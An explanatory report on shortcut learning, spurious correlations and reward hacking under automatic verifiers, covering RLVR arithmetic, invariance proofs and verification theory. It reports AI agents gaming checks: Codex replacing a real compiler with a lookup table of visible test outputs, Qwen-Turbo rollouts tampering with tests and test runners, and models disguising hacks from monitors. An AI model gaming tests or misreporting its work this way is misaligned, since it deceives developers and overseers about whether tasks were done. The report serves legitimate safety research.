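# Can an outside verifier detect and penalise shortcuts and spurious correlations learned by AI models?

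## What shortcuts, spurious correlations and outside verifiers are

In machine learning, a shortcut is a way of passing a check without doing the task the check is meant to test. Developers train and grade AI models with automatic checks because nobody can read millions of answers. For example, developers compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or use a second model to grade the output. Each check tests only part of what the developer cares about, so an output can pass and still be wrong.

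Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts lists of numbers, and supplies three tests that the model can see. The function must turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], [8, 5] into [5, 8], and [4, 4, 0] into [0, 4, 4]. The model writes a function that stores these three lists and their answers in a table, and returns the answer listed for whatever input it receives. All three tests pass, but the function returns nothing for [9, 7] because that list is not in the table.

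A verifier is whatever decides whether an output passes. Here it is the test suite, but it can also be an answer key, a proof checker or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. The table function is an accepted error, or false positive, because the verifier passes it even though it fails the intended task. Verifiers also reject correct outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives the example of a checker that compares text and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

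The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. For the table function, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) attaches two corresponding labels to every answer, one for whether the verifier accepts it and one for whether it is correct. Ordinary training records only acceptance. Developers use a proxy because a perfect judge is rarely available. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, partly because people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out.

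Real coding agents have done what the sorting example describes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building whole programs. The agents could see one set of tests, but not a second, held-out set that combined the same features the way a user would. On one task, writing a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts chose the table because it selected by score on the visible tests.

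Such blatant cases seem to be uncommon. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each tested feature, and this code failed when a test combined features. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents on short competition problems with visible tests, found only two hard-coded answers across all its models and languages. Both came from GPT-5.5 on the same problem, where the model had a nearly correct rule and added an exception for the one test that contradicted it. The researchers inspected by hand only what an LLM judge had flagged, so they could have missed some, but a low count is to be expected on short problems that a model can simply solve.

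### A feature relied on, or an output produced

A spurious feature is a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the two can stop going together in other data. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned where the shapes were.

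At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures from the same source would not distinguish between these rules, but a second data environment can. This is another source or condition of data in which the spurious link changes and the real one holds.

Models that grade text have the same weakness. A preference model learns to score new answers by training on pairs in which someone has marked the better answer. It can end up rewarding attributes that "predict labels without tracking response quality" (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested graders for five of these: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. The researchers rewrote answers to have more of one attribute and tried to keep everything else the same,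 for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, then checked which version the graders preferred. The graders chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. A list is sometimes the better answer, so not all of the choices for structure are errors, and the results also depend on how well the rewrites isolated each attribute.

The sorting table is a different kind of failure, because the check wrongly accepted the model's output and no feature of the input misled the model. This kind of failure arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stalls. Researchers have also made this definition mathematically precise.

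In both forms, the shortcut scores as well as the intended solution. A network that uses position gets the same mark on the original pictures as one that uses shape, and a table passes all three tests, as a real sort does. Training on the score therefore does not favour the intended solution. The two forms differ in whether the model controls the misleading property. A classifier cannot change where the stars and moons appear in its pictures, but a model that writes its own answers can put the misleading property into more and more of them. The outputs that reach the verifier late in training may then look nothing like those its designers tested it on.

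One form can also cause the other. A developer may use a preference model as the verifier for a second model. If the preference model favours longer answers, the second model can earn more reward by padding its own. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) says a primary cause of reward hacking in training from human feedback is that the reward model associates high reward with features such as length, formatting or agreement, which do not make an answer good.

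Reward hacking and shortcut learning were originally studied in separate literatures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical problems that could cause accidents. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its vision. They connected the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a metric stops being reliable once people use it as a target, and warned about agents that tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes the reward. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped a range of failures, many of them in image classifiers, under the name shortcut learning. One network recognised cows on grass but not at the beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.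 It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of each output supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the term. It replaced the preference model used in training from human feedback with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the approach popular, used rules of this kind for mathematics, code and logic. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Checking against an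 answer key gives no credit for padding, but it can still accept a wrong answer.

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as the sorting task. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of answers, called rollouts. The verifier marks each rollout 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training program then compares each mark with the others in its group. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), this comparison gives each rollout a score called its "advantage".

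$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its mark, $m$ is the average mark in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's marks, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Last comes the update: the program adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Then it moves on to other prompts.

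If three of eight rollouts sort properly, two return the table and three crash, the marks are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The formula then gives each crash an advantage of about −1.29, and gives each proper sort and each table +0.77. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

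The same arithmetic gives worse results in two other cases. In the first, perhaps only one rollout in eight passes on a hard prompt, and its advantage is about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that hard prompts with few successes can give a strong training signal. That helps if the one success is genuine, but if it is a table, training strongly reinforces the shortcut. In the second case, all eight rollouts return the table, so every advantage is zero and training on that prompt stops while the log shows a perfect score.

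Training need not favour shortcuts over real solutions. Many training runs include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that, under such a penalty, the best policy keeps the same odds between equally rewarded outputs as the starting model. For example, if a model starts with 20% proper sorts, 10% tables and 70% failures, and training removes nearly all the failures while preserving those odds, the model ends near 67% sorts and 33% tables. The proxy reward rises from 30% to about 100%, and the true reward from 20% to about 67%. The share of tables more than triples, but this is not reward hacking, because the true reward also rises. Reward hacking requires training to shift the odds toward tables. Researchers disagree about how readily this happens. Some think a model mostly carries over the hacking it already had, while others think reinforcement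 learning amplifies it.

An accepted error is exploitable when something in the model's own output triggers it and the model can produce that trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If a faulty test machine passes 5% of wrong programs at random, the model has nothing to learn, because no way of writing the program improves those chances. But if a test suite passes any program with the right three-row table, the model can learn to write that table.

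### Gaps in a check and tampering with it

The sorting table exploits what the tests leave out. A program could also tamper with the tests themselves, by changing the expected answers in the test file or rewriting the test runner so that it always reports success. The defence against this is ordinary computer security, which means keeping the tests where the model cannot write to them. In this report, an outside verifier is a verifier or monitor that is separate from the trained model and that the model cannot alter. Using one stops the tampering but not the sorting table, which still passes the tests.

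*The Verification Horizon* describes an automated review of how the Qwen team's model Qwen-Turbo behaved on software repair tasks. The review flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of rollouts, tampering with the program that runs the tests in 8.25%, and tampering with the tests themselves in 3.69%. A flag marks suspicious behaviour but does not establish that a pass was false. Rollouts flagged for tampering with the test-running program passed less often than the model's rollouts in general (41% against 60%), possibly because agents resort to tampering on tasks they cannot solve.

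The review also flagged 4.32% of rollouts for retrieving a ready-made solution, and 72% of those passed. An agent that does this doesn't tamper with the tests. It can pass because they check only the final code, not where it came from.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort hacks into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are exploiting surface features such as length and politeness, fabricating reasoning around an acceptable answer, exploiting a judge's biases, and rewriting tests, logs or tools. Isolating the verifier from the model addresses the highest level, but the other three remain possible.

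### Noticing, attributing and penalising

Moya and colleagues separate three questions about whether an outside verifier can deal with shortcuts. The easiest is whether anyone can notice that shortcuts are present. An audit is a costly check that reveals whether an accepted output is really correct. Say 1,000 model-written functions have passed the three sorting tests, and the developer pays to audit a random fifty of them and finds that fifteen are tables. The developer now knows that roughly 30% of the accepted functions are false, but not which of the other 950 are.

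A monitor is a second system that works alongside the verifier that gives the reward, and checks whether a given output used a shortcut. It might be an LLM judge that reads the code or a transcript of the model's work, or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity to recognise a behaviour. A monitor can miss a table used as a shortcut, and it can also flag code that really sorts but happens to contain a table.

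The hardest question is whether penalising what the monitor flags produces real solutions. A model that loses reward for tables may start to sort, or it may compute the three expected answers through odd arithmetic that the monitor does not recognise. Moya and colleagues set a standard called selective control, which requires accepted errors to become less probable without making correct answers less probable. They measure accepted errors as a share of all outputs, because the share among accepted outputs can fall even when these errors become more common. For example, if tables go from 10% to 20% of all outputs while proper sorts go from 10% to 60%, the tables' share of accepted outputs halves. A fall in the number of flagged tables is even weaker evidence, because a model that has only learned to disguise its tables would produce the same fall.

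## Proofs about spurious features: why training data alone cannot reveal them

More pictures from the same source would not have revealed that the network told stars from moons by their position. More generally, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that even unlimited correctly labelled examples cannot reveal which features are spurious, unless the learner also knows something about where the examples came from or assumes something about how spurious features behave. An outside verifier that has only the examples and their correct labels has the same limitation.

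### Two processes that produce the same data

The proof starts from a case with a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which is either 0 or 1. In the image version, $X_1$ is the shape of a handwritten digit and $X_2$ is its colour. Half the examples come from one data environment and half from another, but nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

Suppose shape causes the label. Shape is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the shape 75% of the time. Colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, or 85% in the pooled data. Colour is spurious because its link to the label varies between environments.

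Now suppose instead that colour causes the label and shape is spurious. Colour is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the colour 85% of the time. Shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% in the pooled data.

The pooled data are identical in both cases:

| Which features match the label | Share of the data | If shape is the cause | If colour is the cause |
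|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.6375 | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 |

The four shares add up to 1, and in both cases the label is 0 half the time. Multiplying the two match probabilities is valid because, in each process, whether the effect matches the label does not depend on whether the label matches its cause.

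On these data, the best rule is to go by colour, which is right 85% of the time, against 75% for shape. Combining the features does not help, because colour is right more often even when the two disagree (21.25% of all examples, against 11.25% for shape). Now suppose the model is tested in a new environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The colour rule's accuracy falls to 10% if shape was the cause, but stays at 85% if colour was. A verifier that grades the model on pooled examples gets the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the colour rule is a shortcut.

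Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends this to nearly any data. Take a process with some real causes and some spurious features. There is always another process that yields exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, and in which a feature that used to be spurious is a real cause. The proof builds the rival process by reversing the order of events. It draws the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, then the original cause given both:

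$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

where $X_s$ is the spurious feature and $X_v$ the real cause. The equation is just the chain rule of probability, which is why the theorem needs so few assumptions. It assumes that the data come from a causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise, and that the learner gets only pooled pairs of inputs and labels. There is also a technical condition that the spurious feature and the label have a non-zero joint distribution. Nothing depends on the sample size or on the kind of model.

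The theorem is so general that the rival process can be any function, however odd, and someone who knows the subject can often rule it out. A radiologist, for example, knows that a metal token on an X-ray does not cause pneumonia. The theorem does not prevent anyone from using such knowledge, but the knowledge has to come from outside the data. Similarly, in RLVR, it is impossible to tell from a verifier's record of passes alone which passes are wrong.

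### A method that guesses right on one data set and wrong on its mirror image

Several methods claim to remove spurious features without environment labels, and they have produced good results. Lin and colleagues tested two of them on coloured digits. They used the probabilities above to build one data set in which shape causes the label and another in which colour does. In the test data, they lowered the rate at which the spurious feature matched the label to 10%.

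| Method | Given environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the real cause alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

On the first data set, environment inference slightly beats the method that had the labels, but on the second it does far worse than random guessing. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced environment inference, and its analysis explains both results. The method first trains an ordinary model as a reference. It then splits the examples into two artificial environments, chosen so that the features the reference model relies on are as unstable as possible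 between them. Finally, it trains a new model to avoid the unstable features. The paper proves that the split works best when the reference model relies only on the spurious feature.

When shape is the cause, this is roughly what happens. Colour predicts the label better in training, so the reference model learns it and the method discards it. When colour is the cause, the reference model still learns colour, because the pooled data are the same, and the method discards the real cause and keeps shape. The method therefore assumes that whatever an ordinary model learns first is the shortcut. This assumption is often reasonable, but a benchmark on which colour is always the spurious feature cannot test it.

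### How data environments break the tie

The tie disappears once someone records which environment each example came from, because only the causal feature's match rate stays the same across environments. If shape is the cause, its rate is 75% in both environments, while colour's changes from 80% to 90%. If colour is the cause, its rate is 85% in both, while shape's changes from 80% to 70%. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) states the distinction generally: a probability belongs to a single distribution, whereas invariance is a property across several.

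Standard practice in machine learning destroys this information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. For example, the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly between the two sets. Shuffling makes the test data resemble the training data, but it also removes the record of how the data change from one writer to the next.

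Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that uses the environments instead of mixing them. It looks for a representation of the input such that one and the same classifier, placed on top of it, is the best possible in every environment. The version they ran in practice minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

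where $R^e$ is the model's average loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The number $w$ is a dummy that multiplies the model's output. It stays fixed at 1, and the gradient measures whether changing it would lower the loss in that environment.

Suppose shape is the cause. A model that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other. If it is 85% confident in both, it is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so scaling its output down would help in the first and scaling it up would help in the second. Both gradients are therefore non-zero, and the model is penalised. A model that relies on shape is 75% confident, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

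On their Colored MNIST test, which uses these same match rates, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. No model that ignores colour can do better than 75%, because a quarter of the labels disagree with the shape, and a model that saw only grey digits got 73.0%. A verifier that compared the two models on data from the training environments would have scored the one with the shortcut almost 17 points higher.

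IRM is much less reliable than this result suggests. The original guarantee covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues called this requirement pessimistic and found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they had no proof for non-linear models.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM fails. It assumes a simple model in which real and spurious features both follow bell curves centred on a value that depends on the label, and only the spurious features' curves differ between environments. It also assumes infinite data from each environment, so any failure must come from the method itself. If the observed data are a linear mixture of the features, a linear IRM model finds the right predictor when there are more environments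 than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features. A task with a hundred spurious dimensions would need at least 101 environments.

The results are worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments. In an environment that differs enough from those, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse. This existence proof does not establish that training would find such a predictor, but it does mean that a low penalty in training guarantees nothing about distant environments.

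Experiments support this. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reran the Colored MNIST experiment in several variants and found that the practical version of IRM could fail, most visibly when colour was the real cause. The contrast with the 84.7% in *ZIN* suggests that success depends on details of the set-up. Creager and colleagues also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz across image-classification tasks, in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training.

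Even a perfect method depends on the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the right factors do not vary between environments. If photographers in two countries both take 80% of their cow pictures on grass, the link between cows and grass is as steady as the link between cows and their shape.

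Environment labels are also scarce. Lin and colleagues showed that other side information, such as when or where each example was collected, can replace them if two conditions hold. First, once the real causes are known, the side information must add nothing about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be a way to split the data by the side information so that the feature's link to the label changes. Under further assumptions about the features, they proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method. They also proved that a learner cannot create the side information by splitting the data according to the labels, or the inputs and labels together, because such a split violates the first condition.

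In one of their tests, models had to recognise smiling faces, and gender was the spurious feature. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test environment. Their method scored the same with one extra annotation per picture, such as whether the person wore glasses, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given the gender split, scored 75.0%.

The problem is more acute for language models, because reasoning data sets do not come sorted into groups of problems with the same logic and different surfaces. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) therefore builds its own environments. Tools that test a model by altering the task also create a second environment. Whoever builds the environments has to guess which surface features matter, and a shortcut that nobody varied will look like a real cause.

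### How different the environments must be

Having two environments is not enough if they barely differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. For inputs with the same real features, they compare the average of each spurious feature across environments and take the largest gap. $\gamma$ is the root mean square of that gap over all inputs. In the simplest case, where each environment shifts the averages by a fixed amount, $\gamma$ is the largest shift between any two environments.

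Their main statistical results assume a linear model with Gaussian noise. The label is a weighted sum of the real features plus noise, and each spurious feature is some multiple of the label plus noise. Only the multiple changes between environments. If the multiple is the same in every environment, then $\gamma = 0$, and Zhou and colleagues proved that no amount of data can identify the real features. Splitting one shuffled data set into two random halves creates this situation, because both halves have the same distribution.

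When $\gamma$ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is around

$$n^* = C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the total number of dimensions, $k$ the number of real ones, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, and $C$ a constant that depends on the noise and on how the environments vary. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples, every method has a substantial error on some data of this kind. With more than twice $n^*$, there is a method whose error shrinks steadily as the data grow. The square makes separation very valuable. If $\gamma$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the number of examples needed rises 36-fold.

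This scaling assumes that the problem is statistically well behaved near the right answer and that the environments disturb every spurious direction by an amount comparable to $\gamma$. A large shift in one feature is not enough if another feature does not change. Disturbing every direction takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM in their linear model.

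Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tests had 20 dimensions by default, four of them real, and four environments. The full condition would require 17 environments, so the tests illustrate the trend but don't check the theorem. The trend is strong. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of real features that the method found from 20% to 100%, and using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%.

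Their results on real pictures are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a spurious feature, IRM's accuracy on the worst group rose from 74% to 86% when they moved from "low diversity" to "high diversity". But the high-diversity setting also removed the spurious bias that the environments had shared, and ordinary training, which ignores environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. Much of the gain probably came from a weaker shortcut rather than from better information about it.

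In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues constructed data in which the real feature is identifiable and an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas exhaustive search takes exponential time. The construction needs only two environments, and they can differ a lot, so the difficulty doesn't come from the environments being too similar.

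The result establishes a barrier only if there is a search problem in which a hidden combination of a few variables predicts the label, examples are easy to generate, and no efficient algorithm can recover the combination. This assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Many theorists believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows directly from existing results about it.

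The construction takes the hard search problem and adds a single spurious variable, equal to a multiple of the label plus noise, with a different multiple in each environment. Anyone can find that variable quickly by comparing its correlation with the label in the two environments, but finding the real feature remains computationally hard. An outside verifier could therefore notice the shortcut and penalise it, and the model would still have no efficient way to solve the task.

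This is a worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Zhou and colleagues list several structures that let the search run with little computation. In one, each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments and each real feature's does not. They say Colored MNIST and Waterbirds roughly fit that description, while subtler shifts in many dimensions may not.

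### What a certificate of accuracy covers

A verifier could ask whoever trained the model to prove that the model is good, rather than work out the right features itself. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a model for a million dollars and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer wants to know whether 80% is good for the task, without collecting enough data to train a rival model.

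Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning. The verifier can draw its own labelled examples from a distribution $D$ and exchange messages with an untrusted prover, here the seller. At the end it either rejects or outputs a model $h$ that should satisfy

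$$L_D(h) \le L_D(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

where $L_D(h)$ is the error rate of $h$ on $D$, $L_D(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest error rate that any model in some agreed class $\mathcal{H}$ can reach, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. An honest prover must succeed with high probability. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting a worse model accepted.

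If the class of models contains a perfect one, verification is easy. The verifier tests the model on a modest number of fresh examples and counts the mistakes, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on how complicated the class is. If no model in the class is perfect, the verifier can still measure that a model errs 15% of the time, but it cannot tell from this whether 15% is good or poor for the task.

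For some classes, the prover can settle this with a short certificate. One such class is the models that answer 0 below a single cut-off and 1 above it. The prover points out that 10% of the data lie below some value $a$ and have the label 1, and another 10% lie above some value $b \ge a$ and have the label 0. A cut-off low enough to get any of the first group right gets all of the second group wrong. So every cut-off errs on at least 10% of the data, and a model with 11% error is within one percentage point of the best. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes few examples.

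Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to models that combine $d$ such cut-offs. Learning one takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, while verifying one takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$, but with a looser guarantee that allows up to twice the best possible error plus $\varepsilon$. For $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning takes on the order of ten thousand examples and verifying takes a hundred. They also found a class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. According to Shafer, later work established that verification needs at least about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ examples for every class, where $d$ is now a standard measure of the class's complexity. The saving is therefore limited and depends on the class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) added protocols for further classes.

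A second prover reduces the verifier's work further. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) let a verifier choose between two models with the help of two competing provers, one of whom is honest. The provers look up the models' outputs and the correct answers. If their reports conflict, the verifier checks one disputed value itself and from then on relies on the prover who was right about it. Canetti and colleagues proved that looking up a single correct answer can be enough for the verifier to pick a model whose error is close to that of the better one.

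All of these guarantees concern one distribution, which limits their use against spurious features. On the pooled shape-and-colour data, an honest seller could prove that the colour rule errs 15% of the time and that no other rule does better, and the verifier would be right to accept. A pair of competing provers would likewise lead the verifier to choose colour over shape, because the shape rule errs 25% of the time. If shape is the real cause and colour's match rate later falls to 10%, the certified rule errs 90% of the time, even though the certificate remains true of the pooled data.

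The verifier can control where its examples come from. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a proof that the seller ran the training program correctly would not catch a seller who used skewed data. PAC verification would, if the buyer samples from the setting where the model will be used. A few dozen labelled examples from that setting are plenty to expose a colour rule that fails nine times in ten. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) builds such a check into the learning algorithm, which either rejects or returns a classifier with a bound on its error in the test distribution. This also requires samples from the test distribution, which nobody has for conditions that have not yet occurred.

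## Proofs about wrong answers that pass a check: what the verifier's record hides and what audits add

The theorems about spurious features assume that every label is correct. In RLVR the labels can be wrong, because training records only whether the verifier accepted an output. Moya and colleagues worked out what a developer can learn from that record alone and how audits change this.

They sort everything a model might write into three groups. Correct outputs, $G$, do the task and pass. Accepted errors, $H$, pass without doing the task. Everything else, $N$, fails. There is no group for correct outputs that the verifier rejects, because the analysis assumes that this never happens. Training changes how often the model produces each group, but not which outputs belong to it. If $p_G$ is the probability of a correct output and $p_H$ that of an accepted error, then

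$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p}$$

where $p$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ is the "hacked share", the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors. A model that writes 20% proper sorts, 30% lookup tables and 50% crashing programs has $p$ = 50% and $q$ = 60%. Its average reward is $p$, and would be the same if every table were a proper sort.

### Which rewards can be hacked

The formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

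$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ is a policy's average proxy reward and $J_2$ its average true reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the two rooms. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. So leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

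In RLVR, it is easy to find cases where a model's acceptance rate rises while its correctness falls. Suppose a model produces correct sorts 30% of the time and tables, which are wrong but pass the check, 10% of the time. If it shifts to 25% sorts and 20% tables, its acceptance rate rises from 40% to 45%, while its correctness falls from 30% to 25%. The same can happen with any accepted error, as long as the model can shift probability towards it.

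Skalse and colleagues proved that this is close to unavoidable. Suppose the available policies include all those within some small distance of a given one. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all these policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless one reward's weights are a positive multiple of the other's, some small change in the policy usually raises one sum and lowers the other. A finite list of policies allows useful unhackable proxies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected. But training moves a model's probabilities by tiny amounts, so the finite result gives little reassurance about trained models.

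The definition's inventors call it arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only bad pair involves behaviour that training would never find. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### When training drifts towards accepted errors

Moya and colleagues ask when training actually travels from the better policy to the worse one. They study an idealised form of training called gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises $p$ fastest. The direction is exact, with none of the noise that comes from sampling a few rollouts. Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

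$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. The term $(1-q)\dot{p}$ is the correctness that the model gains because more of its outputs pass. The term $p\dot{q}$ is the correctness that it loses because errors make up more of what passes. Moya and colleagues proved that a training run contains reward hacking, meaning two moments between which reward rises and correctness falls, exactly when $p\dot{q} > (1-q)\dot{p}$ at some point along the way.

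A rising hacked share is therefore not enough. What makes the share rise in the first place is the sign of a sum:

$$v \cdot w + q\,|v|^2, \qquad v = \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G, \quad w = \bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N$$

Here $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are directions in the model's parameter space. Each is the gradient of one group's log-probability, so moving along $\bar{s}_H$ increases the probability of accepted errors fastest. Moving along $v$ favours accepted errors over correct outputs, and moving along $w$ favours correct outputs over failures. The hacked share grows when the sum is positive.

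The term with $q$ in front is the hack bias, which is never negative. Errors that pass the check are rewarded like any other passing answer, so training pushes the model towards them in proportion to how common they already are.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that turns failures into correct outputs increases errors even more. Suppose a model's programs crash because it ignores the examples in the prompt. Learning to use the examples would produce more proper sorts, but it might produce still more tables, which contain only the examples. Negative leakage counteracts the hack bias and can cancel it.

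In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each group and turns the three scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. The leakage is then always −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows whenever errors outnumber correct outputs among the passes. For the sorting task, this gives:

| Sorts / tables / crashes | Hack bias | Leakage | Tables' share of passes | Rate of change of proper sorts |
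|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% / 70% | 0.67 | −1 | Falls | +0.050 |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 1.20 | −1 | Rises | +0.032 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 1.50 | −1 | Rises | −0.002 |

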